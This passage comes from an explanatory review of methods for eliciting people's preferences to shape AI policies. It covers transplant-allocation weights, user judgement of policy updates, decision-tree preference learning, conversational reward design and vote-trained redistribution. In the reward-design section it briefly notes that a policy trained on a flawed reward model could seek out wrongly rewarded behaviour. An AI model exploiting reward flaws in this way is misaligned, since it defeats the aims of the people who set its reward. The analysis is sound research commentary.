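A respondent who prefers A must have 0.8w + 0.6(1 − w) greater than 0.6w + 0.8(1 − w), so w is above 0.5. The next pair might tie at w = 0.75, where 1.7 more life years are worth as much as 15 more percentage points of survival. If the respondent prefers the extra survival, w lies between 0.5 and 0.75. An answer of "too close to call" would put w very near 0.75.

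With six outcomes, each answer cuts off part of a five-dimensional region of weights instead of part of a line. The first phase of the algorithm makes up to 30 cuts, stopping early if the region becomes small enough. This works well in practice, but it can stall before the region is small, and there is no proven limit on how many questions it needs.

The second phase relies on a geometric fact. Among results whose squared rescaled values add up to 1, the one a respondent likes best has values in the same proportions as their weights. For instance, if the weights are in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8, result B scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, while A scores only 0.96. Finding someone's favourite result therefore reveals their weights. The algorithm searches for it as follows:

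1. Create millions of candidate results, so closely spaced that one of them must be near the favourite. Remove those that the first phase has already ruled out.
2. Draw a small random sample and have the respondent compare pairs until the sample is in order from best to worst.
3. Remove every candidate that cannot beat the best result so far under any weights that fit the answers.
4. Repeat until few candidates remain, then find the best by direct comparison.

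For d outcomes and a permitted error of ε in the weights, the number of questions grows like this, leaving out constants:

any method, at least: d × log(1/ε)

this algorithm, on average at most: d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε)) + 30

With six outcomes and ε = 0.05, the first expression is about 18 and the second about 960. In simulations with random weights, the algorithm needed fewer questions than either phase alone and about as many as an earlier method with a nearly optimal bound. When the simulated answers contained errors, the algorithm's weights were 30% more accurate than the earlier method's.

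The guarantee assumes that every answer is correct. Step 3 can combine several answers to remove one candidate, so small errors can add up. The researchers limit this accumulation and leave a small margin around each cut in the first phase. These safeguards improve on procedures in which one careless answer permanently excludes the right weights, but they protect only against mistakes in comparing results of nearly equal value.

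### What the respondents preferred

Zilberstein and colleagues sent the survey to members of unnamed academic communities. Of the 26 people who completed it, 14 had a doctorate, 16 were 35 or younger and 15 lived in the US Northeast. The researchers don't report whether any respondent was a patient, a donor's relative or a transplant professional. They compare the sample size to the number of large US transplant centres, but the comparison doesn't show whether academics share those centres' views.

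Each question showed two results side by side, both as rates and as yearly totals. In one published example, choosing the second option meant 692 fewer deaths on the waiting list each year but 95 fewer transplants, 55 of them for patients from distressed communities. Respondents answered between 17 and 74 questions, about 40 on average. Another 22 people gave up after about eight questions, and the researchers removed them from the study. People who find such comparisons hard or meaningless are probably the most likely to leave, so the findings may make the questions look easier than they are.

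The table shows the average weights. The last column, calculated from the weights and ranges, gives the improvement in each outcome that raises utility by 0.01.

| Outcome | Mean weight | Standard deviation | Improvement worth 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 years |
| Waiting-list survival | 0.28 | 0.20 | 1.8 points |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 0.09 | 5 points |
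| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 0.09 | 0.08 | 6.7 points |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 0.16 | 6 points |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 250 miles |

The weights are hard to interpret without the ranges. If the questions had allowed distances up to 2,000 miles, the weight on distance would have been almost twice as large for a respondent with the same preferences. A similar effect distorted an analysis that put the weight of proximity in the old lung policy at 81%. Alcorn points out that this figure came from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and that the weight was far lower for realistic distances.

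To check the weights, the researchers asked each respondent ten more questions about random pairs. The learned utility predicted 75.8% of these answers. Excluding the 12 "too close to call" answers, which count as correct only if the utilities are exactly equal, it predicted 80.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. One in five clear preferences therefore contradicted the learned weights. Either the respondents were inconsistent or their preferences were not linear, and repeating some of the questions would have helped to tell which. Either way, the theoretical accuracy of 0.05 does not hold for real people.

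Zilberstein and colleagues also report 93.6% agreement on clear preferences when they allow a margin of 0.1, and they call this agreement nearly perfect. The margin is too generous because it counts a prediction as correct even if the respondent chose the option whose utility was lower by up to 0.1. At the average weights, a difference of 0.1 is equivalent to about 4.6 life years for every donor heart.

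Language models provided another test of the linear form, since they can take account of thresholds and stated principles. Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in words. Three language models read these respondents' earlier answers and explanations and predicted the validation answers:

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Linear utility | 82.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.6–73.1% |
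| Language model that also sees the linear prediction | 72.3–79.2% |
| Linear utility for clear cases, language model for close ones | 74.6–77.7% |

No combination beat the linear utility, but its lead over the best combination was four answers out of 130. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 mini and a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters, were also small. The comparison shows that a simple formula predicts these respondents at least as well as these models do, but it doesn't establish that their preferences are linear, because nobody fitted a utility with thresholds to the same answers.

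### From weights to a policy

The policy did not learn by standard reinforcement learning. Zilberstein and colleagues instead adapted an imitation method from their earlier paper, *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026). It has three steps:

1. An optimisation program receives the complete records for January to March 2019, including every later donor and patient. With this hindsight, it finds the allocation with the highest utility under the average weights.
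2. A neural network learns to rank patients so that its first choices match the program's. A patient's score is the predicted gain in life years plus a learned correction, which reflects the other outcomes and the value of keeping some patients for later hearts.
3. When a new heart arrives, the policy gives it to the patient with the highest score, without knowing what will happen next.

The study uses the stakeholders' preferences only in the first step, to set the goal of the program that the network imitates. The same weights could set the goal of a reinforcement learning algorithm, but someone would first have to convert yearly rates into rewards for single decisions.

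For the test, the simulator replayed donor and patient arrivals from April to December 2019, with a limit of 1,000 nautical miles between donor and recipient. The greedy rule in the table gives each heart to the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years. The hindsight optimum again uses information about the future, so no real policy could be expected to match it.

| Outcome (monthly average) | Status quo | Greedy rule | New policy | Hindsight optimum |
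|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| Waiting-list survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, distressed communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Distance in miles | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
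| Share of the hindsight optimum | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The new policy did better than the status quo on five of the six outcomes, although the difference in waiting-list survival was negligible. Hearts travelled 20% farther, which carries some medical risk because a heart lasts less than four hours outside the body.

### How much the 0.66 depends on the scales

The shares in the last row depend on where each scale starts, which is arbitrary. Life years start at 5, for example, so the status quo's 4.53 years count slightly below zero. If every scale started at zero, with the same trade-offs between outcomes, each policy's utility would rise by about 0.53, and nobody's preference between any two policies would change. But the status quo would reach 0.84 of the optimum, the greedy rule 0.96 and the new policy just over 0.97. The headline contrast between 0.66 and 0.95 therefore makes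 the study's measure of the current system's failings look more precise than it is.

Measuring progress from a reference policy, as in the reward-repair experiments, avoids this problem. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the status quo and the optimum, and the greedy rule closes 77%.

The greedy rule uses none of the respondents' answers, yet it achieves about nine-tenths of the new policy's improvement over the status quo. The survey does support the rule's aim of maximising life years, which got the highest weight. But it adds only the remaining 0.011 of utility to the policy itself, nearly all of it from higher transplant rates for the two disadvantaged groups. Patients from distressed communities gain 5.4 percentage points and patients who are hard to match gain 3.3, while each heart yields about 0.1 fewer life years. Many people would think that a good exchange. However, the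 study reports no margins of error for these results, so it is unclear whether such a small advantage in utility would hold up in other years.

### Predicted life years and the old policy's aims

About nine-tenths of the new policy's advantage over the status quo comes from predicted life years. Nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else, so the simulator estimates it with a standard statistical survival model. Although the test months were new to the policy, the survival model behind its scores uses data from 1987 to 2022, which include those months.

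The simulator also appears to use the same kind of prediction to choose patients and to score the result. A policy that favors patients with high predictions will tend to select those whose prospects the model overestimates, and the overestimates then raise its score. The status quo does not use these predictions, so its score is not inflated in this way. The true difference is therefore probably smaller than the simulated gap between 4.53 and 10.10 years. Without life years, the new policy's lead would shrink from 0.133 to about 0.012.

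The status quo was also not designed to maximise this utility. According to *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation*, its main purpose is to prevent deaths among the sickest patients on the waiting list, and it does not directly optimise survival after a transplant. One would therefore expect it to score low on a utility that gives life years the largest weight. *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* cites evidence that the 2018 reform reduced deaths on the waiting list, along with the criticism that many of the patients it favours are also the most likely to die after a transplant.

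In the simulation, though, the status quo had no advantage even in waiting-list survival. All four policies had rates between 87.3% and 87.6%, so the outcome with the second-highest weight barely affected the comparison. Respondents had spent many of their questions on survival rates from 50% to 100%, a far wider range than these policies produced. Zilberstein and colleagues deliberately ask about results that may be impossible so that the weights stay usable when donor supply or medical practice changes. The method tested with language models on imagined epidemics also asked about such results. The drawback is that people answer questions about trade-offs that no current policy has to make.

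### Whose preferences, and how to combine them

Other groups might well give different weights, and a survey of academics cannot show how patients and surgeons would disagree about heart allocation. In the lung exercise, the general public gave post-transplant survival 64% of the combined weight for survival and urgency, while transplant hospital professionals gave it 44%. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked access for previous donors first, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

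Still, the new policy's lead over the status quo does not depend much on the exact weights. If the other five weights kept their proportions, distance would need more than half of the total weight for the status quo to rank higher. The main exception would be people who care almost only about waiting-list survival, for whom the two policies are practically equal. The choice between the new policy and the greedy rule is more sensitive to the weight people give equal access.

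Averaging hides some of this disagreement. The weight on hard-to-match patients has a standard deviation of 0.16, larger than its mean of 0.10, so a few respondents must have cared a great deal about these patients and most very little. The average also depends on how each person's weights are scaled. Suppose one person puts all their weight on life years and another splits it equally between life years and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weight on life years is 0.75. If the squares of each person's weights add up to 1 and the researchers rescale only the average to add up to 1, it is 0.71, because the second person then has more total weight. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging needs a common scale and that other rules are possible, such as the medians and welfare functions developed for conflicting preferences.

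Academics have little to gain from misreporting their preferences, but a transplant centre might benefit from doing so because its income and reputation depend on the policy. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026), by the same five researchers, warns that reported preferences may not reflect people's real ethical priorities and recommends designing the questions and the aggregation to account for this. The heart study uses a plain average, which a respondent can shift by exaggerating.

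The respondents also never judged the policy derived from their answers. The survey's interface could have shown the six results for the status quo and the new policy side by side in one more question. The answers to that question would have revealed whether respondents accept 121 more miles of travel for the predicted gains, without relying on the weights, the average or the scales.

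## Experiments in which people judge a policy or its update

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat studied how people judge the policy that results from their feedback, a step that the heart study left out. Participants corrected a program's behaviour in a small grid world and then decided whether the updated policy was better than the original. This is difficult because an update can fix the situation that the user complained about but make the policy worse elsewhere.

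### Choosing which runs to show

Solomon and colleagues propose a loop that gives the user a veto over each update:

1. The user watches the policy and gives corrective feedback.
2. The system produces an updated policy.
3. The user sees demonstrations of both policies.
4. The user accepts the new policy or keeps the old one.

Reward repair also uses comparisons of two policies' runs, but it passes the answers to a learning algorithm, while here a single answer decides whether the update takes effect.

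The demonstrations affect what users can find out. One group in the experiment saw both policies on the board where they had given their feedback, and another saw them on random boards. A third group saw "salient-contrast" demonstrations, on boards chosen using a set of heuristics to show informative differences between the two policies' behavior. A control group saw no demonstrations, and the system adopted every update automatically.

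If an update changes the policy's behaviour on only 2 of 18 boards, a randomly chosen board has a one in nine chance of revealing the change. *I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) proposed comparing agents by showing where their policies disagree, because existing summaries of an agent's behaviour were of limited use for comparisons. But a striking disagreement doesn't show how often the policies disagree, so one dramatic failure could turn a user against an update that helps on most boards.

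### Accepting updates that did not help

The researchers recruited 308 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Participants earned £7 an hour plus a bonus of up to £1, and typically took about 25 minutes. After the researchers excluded people who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, 280 participants remained: 69 in the control group, 62 who saw the same board, 76 who saw random boards and 73 who saw salient contrasts. The researchers had trained the policies in advance, so the experiment tested people's judgement rather than a learning algorithm. They also fixed the reward that determined which policy was better.

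Each choice was scored both by the policies' performance on the feedback board and by their average performance over 18 boards. In the control group, 74% of updates improved performance on the feedback board, but only 65% improved the average. Someone who accepted every update would therefore be right about 65% of the time by the 18-board average.

People who saw the same board were the best judges of whether the policy had improved on that board. People who saw salient contrasts were the best judges of whether it had improved in general. The difference was largest for updates that didn't help:

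| Type of update | Measure of a correct choice | Same board | Salient contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the policy | Feedback board | 89.8% | 77.7% |
| Did not improve the policy | Average over 18 boards | 42.0% | 72.7% |

People who saw the same board accepted 58% of the updates that did not improve the policy in general. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a bias in which participants assume by default that their feedback has helped. They link this bias to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems.

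The bias is plausible but probably not the whole explanation. In the control group, at least 9% of all updates improved the feedback board without improving the average, which is about a quarter of the updates that failed to help in general. In those cases, a replay of the feedback board would have shown a real improvement, so accepting the update would have been reasonable given what was on the screen. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask some participants to judge updates based on a stranger's feedback. If people accept those updates less often than ones based on their own feedback, after seeing the same demonstrations, they are giving their own feedback too much credit.

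Users can do better than accepting every update only by rejecting unhelpful ones. If 65% of updates help, a user who rejects 42% of the unhelpful ones must accept more than 77% of the helpful ones to do better than automatic acceptance. That threshold falls to 61% for a user who rejects 72.7% of the unhelpful ones.

The statistical tests overstate how certain these results are. The researchers used a test that compares every observation in one group with every observation in the other and counts how often the first is higher. Groups of 73 and 62 people give only 4,526 such pairs, but the reported count for general accuracy is 24,771, so the researchers must have treated each decision as a separate observation. One person's decisions are not independent, because a careful participant will make several good ones. A gap of 30 percentage points would probably still be significant under a stricter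 test, but some of the smaller differences might not be.

A later version of the work adds a second study, which used the same four kinds of demonstration in FruitBot, an arcade game that researchers use as a benchmark. Solomon and colleagues report that salient contrasts again helped people judge whether an update had improved behaviour in new situations, mostly by showing when an update had made it worse. Seeing the same situation again was better for checking whether a specific correction had worked. Finding this in two quite different games makes it less likely that the result depends on the layout of one grid.

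### Trust and satisfaction

Better choices also led to better final policies in the first study. The average score was 9.77 with salient contrasts, 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 in the control group. Showing people random boards and letting them reject updates was therefore enough to achieve more than half of the gain that salient contrasts produced over the control group.

At the end, participants chose whether the trained agent or they themselves should do the task. People who had seen salient contrasts chose the agent most often, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the random-board group, not the other two groups. More delegation is only desirable if the agent is good enough, and there was some evidence that it was. Within the salient-contrast group, people who delegated had better agents than people who didn't, while the other groups showed no such difference.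 On a scale where 4 meant that the agent and the participant were equally skilled, the salient-contrast group rated the agent at 3.64 on average, compared with 3.09 in the control group, so even the salient-contrast group tended to think they could do the task better themselves.

People's ratings of the demonstrations were a poor measure of how much they had learned. Overall ratings did not differ significantly between groups. When asked whether the demonstrations showed how their feedback had changed the agent, people who saw the same board gave the highest rating, 5.06 out of 7, compared with 4.55 from those who saw salient contrasts. So an organisation that replays the situation people complained about may leave them satisfied but unaware that the policy has got worse in other situations. Solomon and colleagues suggest showing both kinds of demonstration, which seems the obvious solution.

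The task was deliberately easy, so that participants could spot bad moves. The effects of a transplant policy, however, are visible only across thousands of patients. A salient contrast between two transplant policies would probably be a heart that the old policy gives to one patient and the new policy gives to another. Judging that case would bring back the decision-level questions that the heart study was designed to avoid, so people would have to compare results for the whole system instead.

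### Preferences about the structure of a policy

In the grid-world study, participants could judge the policies only by their behaviour. Another possibility is to train policies that people can read. *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses decision trees, which choose an action through a series of simple questions. A small tree for the pandemic might be: "Are more than eight hospital beds full? If so, tighten restrictions. If not, are infections falling? If so, loosen restrictions." A resident could object to the threshold of eight beds without watching a simulated epidemic.

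People may also care about properties of the whole tree, such as how many questions it takes to reach a decision. A reward given at each step cannot easily express such a preference. The algorithm, PASTEL, therefore describes each tree by a short list of features and learns how much weight the respondent gives to each one. It alternates between learning preferences and creating policies:

1. Train an expert policy on the ordinary reward, and create a varied set of trees that imitate it.
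2. Remove every tree that is not on the Pareto front for these features.
3. Ask the respondent which of two remaining trees they prefer, choosing a pair for which the two possible answers would change the estimated weights in opposite directions.
4. Update several separate estimates of the weights.
5. For each estimate, breed new trees by keeping high-scoring ones, swapping branches between them and randomly changing some of their questions. Then return to step 2.

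The second step assumes that everyone agrees on which direction is better for each feature, for example that fewer questions are always preferable.

To see how an answer changes the weights, suppose the trees decide on loans and the features are the approval rate and fairness. Tree A scores 0.9 and 0.5, and tree B scores 0.6 and 0.7. A company whose true weights are 0.3 for approvals and 0.8 for fairness values A at 0.67 and B at 0.74, so it usually chooses B. If the current estimate gives both features a weight of 0.5, A looks slightly better, with a predicted chance of 51% of being preferred. The update rule is:

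new weights = old weights + rate × (answer − predicted chance) × (features of A − features of B)

The answer is 1 for A and 0 for B. With a learning rate of 0.1, choosing B moves the weights to about 0.485 for approvals and 0.510 for fairness. Getting close to the company's weights takes many such small steps.

Milani and colleagues used a formula to generate all the preferences in their experiments, and no people took part. They explain that they didn't want to burden users with a study their question didn't require. The simulated preferences depended on the policy's reward, the depth of the tree, the number of end points, and whether the tree used a particular input or action. The researchers simulated 35 sets of weights and ran each three times in two small environments. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and in PotholeWorld it changes lanes to avoid potholes.

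PASTEL produced better-aligned policies than both baselines, after 20 questions in CartPole and 40 in PotholeWorld. The first baseline, VIPER, trains trees to imitate an expert and selects the one with the highest reward, without asking about preferences. It is a weak baseline here because the simulated respondents gave reward only a quarter of the total weight on average. The second, a randomised duel, asks the respondent to compare the tree they have preferred so far with a random alternative. It does not infer why the respondent prefers one tree, so it cannot use the answers to design a better one.

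Removing parts of PASTEL gave more informative results. A score of 1 is the best alignment that the same breeding method achieved when it knew the true weights:

| Version | PotholeWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| No new trees | 0.935 | 0.887 |
| All questions first, then new trees | 0.716 | 0.986 |
| No removal of inferior trees | 0.967 | 0.964 |
| Random pairs of trees | 0.971 | 0.988 |

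In PotholeWorld, asking all the questions first and then breeding trees gave much worse results than breeding none. Milani and colleagues explain that the initial trees were poor, so comparing them revealed little about which good trees the respondent would prefer. The breeding step then apparently optimised a flawed estimate of the preferences, much as a larger network exploits a flawed proxy. Asking again about the new trees corrected the estimate. This is good evidence for consulting people repeatedly while a policy develops, although the respondent was simulated, so fatigue was not a factor. Choosing the pairs carefully, however, made little difference.

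The claim that PASTEL copes well with noisy answers is harder to assess because either the paper's formula for noise or its labels for the easy and hard conditions must be reversed. In the printed formula, a setting called β multiplies the difference in value between two trees, so a higher β makes the respondent more consistent. If the values differ by 0.1, the respondent picks the better tree 73% of the time at β = 10 and over 99% of the time at β = 50. But the paper labels β = 10 as the easy condition and β = 50 as the hard one.

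It is also unclear whether people have stable preferences about how deep a tree is. A doctor who has to check every recommendation may well want a shallow tree. A patient may not care about depth but object strongly to a question about age anywhere in the tree. PASTEL could include that objection as a feature, but someone would have to think of it before the comparisons start.

### Building a reward from a conversation

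Instead of fixing the features in advance, Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, let each participant explain what matters. Their method is based on the idea that people often work out their preferences only when they have to think about a new situation. It produces a separate reward model for each person, as follows:

1. An algorithm sorts a pool of runs into clusters and shows the participant a typical run from each.
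2. The participant explains in one to three sentences whether the behaviour fits a value such as respect.
3. A language model writes a guess about what the participant is paying attention to and suggests other things to consider.
4. The participant responds, and can go back and explain the first runs again after a change of mind.
5. The language model classifies a second pool of runs, and the participant explains the one about which the model is least certain.

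The model's uncertainty about a run is 1 − |P(respectful) − P(disrespectful)|. If the two probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.9, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.02. The finished reward model is a language model that reads the whole conversation and a text version of a new run, then gives a reward of 1 if the run fits the participant's definition and 0 if it doesn't.

In the first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo judged whether an agent behaved respectfully in a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. The agent could pick apples, collect garbage and enter its neighbours' orchards. In the second study, nine people from the same university judged dilemmas from the Moral Machine, in which a self-driving car must either stay on course or swerve, with different victims in each case. The conversations took an average of 16 minutes in the first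 study and 18 in the second. Each participant then labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the reward models.

Blair and colleagues compared the method with a language model that had read participants' explanations but not the reflective part of the conversation. They also trained small neural networks on participants' labels:

| Method | Respect | Driving dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
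| Conversation with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Explanations without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person, 30 labels each | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone, 30 labels each | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful runs, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. The language models needed only four examples per person for respect and six for the driving dilemmas. But in the dilemmas, networks with 30 labels did much better than the conversation. Labelling 50 dilemmas took participants about 12 minutes, less time than the conversation, so the saving in examples was not a saving in people's time. (The networks in the table received a list of each dilemma's characteristics. With images instead, the separate networks reached 67% and the shared one 77%.)

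The advantage of reflection was statistically clear in the first study but borderline in the second, where the estimated gain was 12 percentage points, with a plausible range of 4 to 27. The interpretation of the gain is also uncertain, because participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, when some of them had changed their minds. A model given only their earlier explanations is then predicting opinions they no longer hold. Reflection may have helped people express what they already thought, or it may have changed what they thought and then recorded the change.

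It is also unclear whether the versions with and without reflection used the same information. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) reports the same accuracies as the 2025 paper but describes the version without reflection as using only the explanations from the first stage. The 2025 paper describes it as also using the example chosen for its uncertainty. If the 2024 description is right, part of the gain could come from the extra example given to the version with reflection.

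In the first study, seven of the 21 participants chose to explain the initial runs again, and several said in interviews that the language model's suggestions had led them to reconsider what respect meant. Others kept their original definition. Blair and colleagues regard such revisions as a benefit of reflection. They may be right, but if the model suggests to everyone that collecting garbage is respectful, many people may add it to their definitions for that reason alone. Giving different participants different suggestions would show how much the suggestions affect the final reward. This comparison would be especially important in a public consultation, where whoever writes the prompts could influence thousands of people in the same direction.

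The researchers did not train any agents on these reward models, but they cite earlier work in which an agent's accuracy was similar to its reward model's. However, a reward model with 68% balanced accuracy is wrong in nearly a third of cases, and a policy trained on it could learn to seek out the behaviour that the model wrongly rewards. The studies also used language models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation, so current ones might well be more accurate, with or without reflection.

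### Different meanings of respect

The studies provide better evidence of how differently people understand "respect". From the conversations, Blair and colleagues identified 12 features that participants used to judge it. One participant considered only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others used seven features each. Some thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had done so first. Others cared whether the agent collected garbage before eating apples. Only one pair of participants used exactly the same features.

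Several of these definitions do not fit an ordinary reward function, which scores each step from the current situation and action. Whether an agent picked up garbage before taking an apple depends on the order of events, so the reward needs memory of earlier events. The language model can judge the order because it reads the whole run. A designer who had only asked participants to set weights for apples and garbage would have missed that order mattered to them.

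Participants also disagreed about the same runs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.336 for respect and 0.460 for the driving dilemmas. If both answers were equally common, a kappa of 0.336 would mean that two people gave the same answer about two thirds of the time. Some of this disagreement has causes other than differing values, but nobody labelled the same run twice, so we can't tell how often people would have changed their own answers.

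Blair and colleagues argue that the differences are real because a network trained on everyone's answers about respect did no better than chance, despite having 630 labels. This argument is weaker than it looks because everyone labelled the same runs, of which there were at most 50. People also agreed more often than chance, so a good enough model should have been able to learn at least the common part of their answers. The network's failure therefore also reflects the limited training data. The conversations are stronger evidence because people gave incompatible reasons in their own words.

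Stakeholders in a consultation may therefore vote for "respectful" behaviour and find out only when the policy acts that they disagree about what it means. The value-system algorithm relies on people having a common definition of a value, and these 21 people had none for respect.

### What respondents saw and whom they can represent

The studies asked about different things, which limits how far their results can be compared:

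| Study | What respondents judged | Who answered | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solomon and colleagues | Runs of an old and a new policy | 280 online workers | Choosing the policy with the higher reward |
| Milani and colleagues | Features of two decision trees | A formula | A tree that suits the formula's weights |
| Blair and colleagues, respect | Single runs, with reasons | 21 people at one university | Predicting each person's later labels |
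| Blair and colleagues, driving | Dilemmas, with reasons | 9 people at the same university | Predicting each person's later labels |

Watching runs lets people see a policy's consequences, but only in the situations chosen for display. The policy's structure covers every situation, but people can read it only if the policy is small enough. People's reasons can reveal considerations the designers left out, but may be incomplete. One participant in the driving study reported deciding a few hard cases by instinct or "vibes". The methods could be combined by having a conversation to find out what people care about, asking them for comparisons during training, and letting them choose between the old and new policies before the update takes effect. When an update affects many people, the last step would also need a rule for counting their votes.

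How much a small sample matters depends on the question. Randomly assigning 280 online workers is a good way to test whether one kind of demonstration exposes bad updates better than another, since this probably depends more on attention and memory than on having a stake in the policy. The size of the effect could still differ for experts, as Solomon and colleagues acknowledge. A sample of 21 people is also enough to show that definitions of respect vary, since this requires only two people who disagree.

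Such samples cannot show how common each view is, or that no important view is missing. Even in a random sample of 21 people, a concern shared by 13% of the public would have a one-in-20 chance of not coming up. With nine people, the same is true of a concern shared by 28%. These samples were not random. In the driving study, participants raised, among other things, the question of whether to save younger people before older ones, but the oldest participant was 33.

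## Votes and public consultations used to shape a policy

A vote can reach far more people than an interview, and it has a set rule for combining their answers. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to divide money among the players of an online game, rewarding it for winning simulated votes. Thousands of real players then voted on it. The players were online workers, but they had a small stake in the policy because it affected their pay.

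### The investment game

Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player always gets 10, and the other three get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 each, depending on the group. Each player decides privately how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution policy divides it among the players, based on what everyone received and contributed in that round.

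Koster and colleagues compared the learned policy with three standard rules. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins that they contributed. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, while the others have 4 each and contribute everything. The fund grows from 17 to 27.2 coins, and the rules divide it like this:

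| Rule | Rich player | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

When people played the game, contributions declined under equal shares because a player who contributed nothing still received a share. The libertarian rule raised contributions but left the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer players learned to contribute more but the rich player did not, which limited the size of the fund.

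### Training a policy to win votes

Five steps led from people's behaviour to the policy and the final vote:

1. About 4,000 people played pilot versions of the game, under rules that the researchers had chosen.
2. Neural networks learned to imitate how these people contributed.
3. The researchers wrote a formula that predicts votes from payouts.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy 10,000 times to win more simulated votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. The researchers chose this opponent because it had won a tournament among simulated voters.
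5. New groups of people played ten rounds under the learned policy and ten under a rival, then voted for one of them.

The voting formula has the same shape as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(vote for A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B)))

A player's relative payout is their payout divided by their coins, added up over the ten rounds. For a player with 2 coins per round, one extra coin over the whole game adds 0.5 to the relative payout, which raises the chance of winning that player's vote from 50% to 67%. An extra coin for the rich player raises the chance only to 53%. The training therefore favoured moving money to the poorer players, and would have done so even if they had not outnumbered the rich player. Koster and colleagues based the formula on pilot games, in which relative payout had predicted votes best. In the later votes against the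 libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, however, absolute payout, which the formula leaves out, had the stronger statistical link with people's votes.

After the vote, the group played four more paid rounds. A lottery chose the policy for these rounds, and each policy's chance equalled its share of the four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The table shows the learned policy's share of the votes. In the last column, simulated players supplied the votes:

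| Coins for each of the other three players | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against liberal egalitarian, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.0% |
| 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 70.7% | 59.9% | 64.5% | 51.9% |

Overall, the learned policy won 66.1% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule and 60.8% against the libertarian one. Koster and colleagues report 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule, but their counts for the five conditions add up to 951 of 1,768 votes, or 53.8%. They also combine the two most unequal conditions, where the learned policy won 47.4%, and find no reliable difference there. Combining them obscures the policy's weaker result in the most unequal condition, where it won only 43.5%.

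The simulation predicted a narrow win for the learned policy in every condition, but real people's support for it varied by 21 percentage points. Some of that variation is chance. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical when everybody has 10 coins, yet the learned policy won 59.9% of the vote against one and 64.5% against the other.

The learned policy mostly resembles the liberal egalitarian rule, but it pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. Koster and colleagues tested it against human referees, 61 former players who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. The players gave the learned policy 63.3% of their votes. The referees had practised on only a few games with simulated players, while the algorithm had run about five million games under its own policy, so the result is weak evidence of what an experienced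 person could design.

### The majority and the richest player

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a policy trained to win majorities can favour the many at the expense of the few. In their game, the rich are the minority. If the players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins and everyone contributes everything, the liberal egalitarian rule returns 8.8 coins to each player. This more than doubles the poorer players' money but leaves the rich player with 1.2 coins less than if they had contributed nothing.

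Researchers trained a second policy with simulated players that adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings instead of imitating people. When players had unequal numbers of coins, this policy paid out mainly to the poorer players and little to the rich one. Human players in the rich role soon stopped contributing, which left less for everybody, and 57.2% of players preferred the original policy.

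Exploiting the minority failed because the fund depended on the minority's money. Most minorities have no such leverage. For example, heart patients who are hard to match have nothing to withhold from the other patients, so a policy that won votes by neglecting them would not fail for the same reason.

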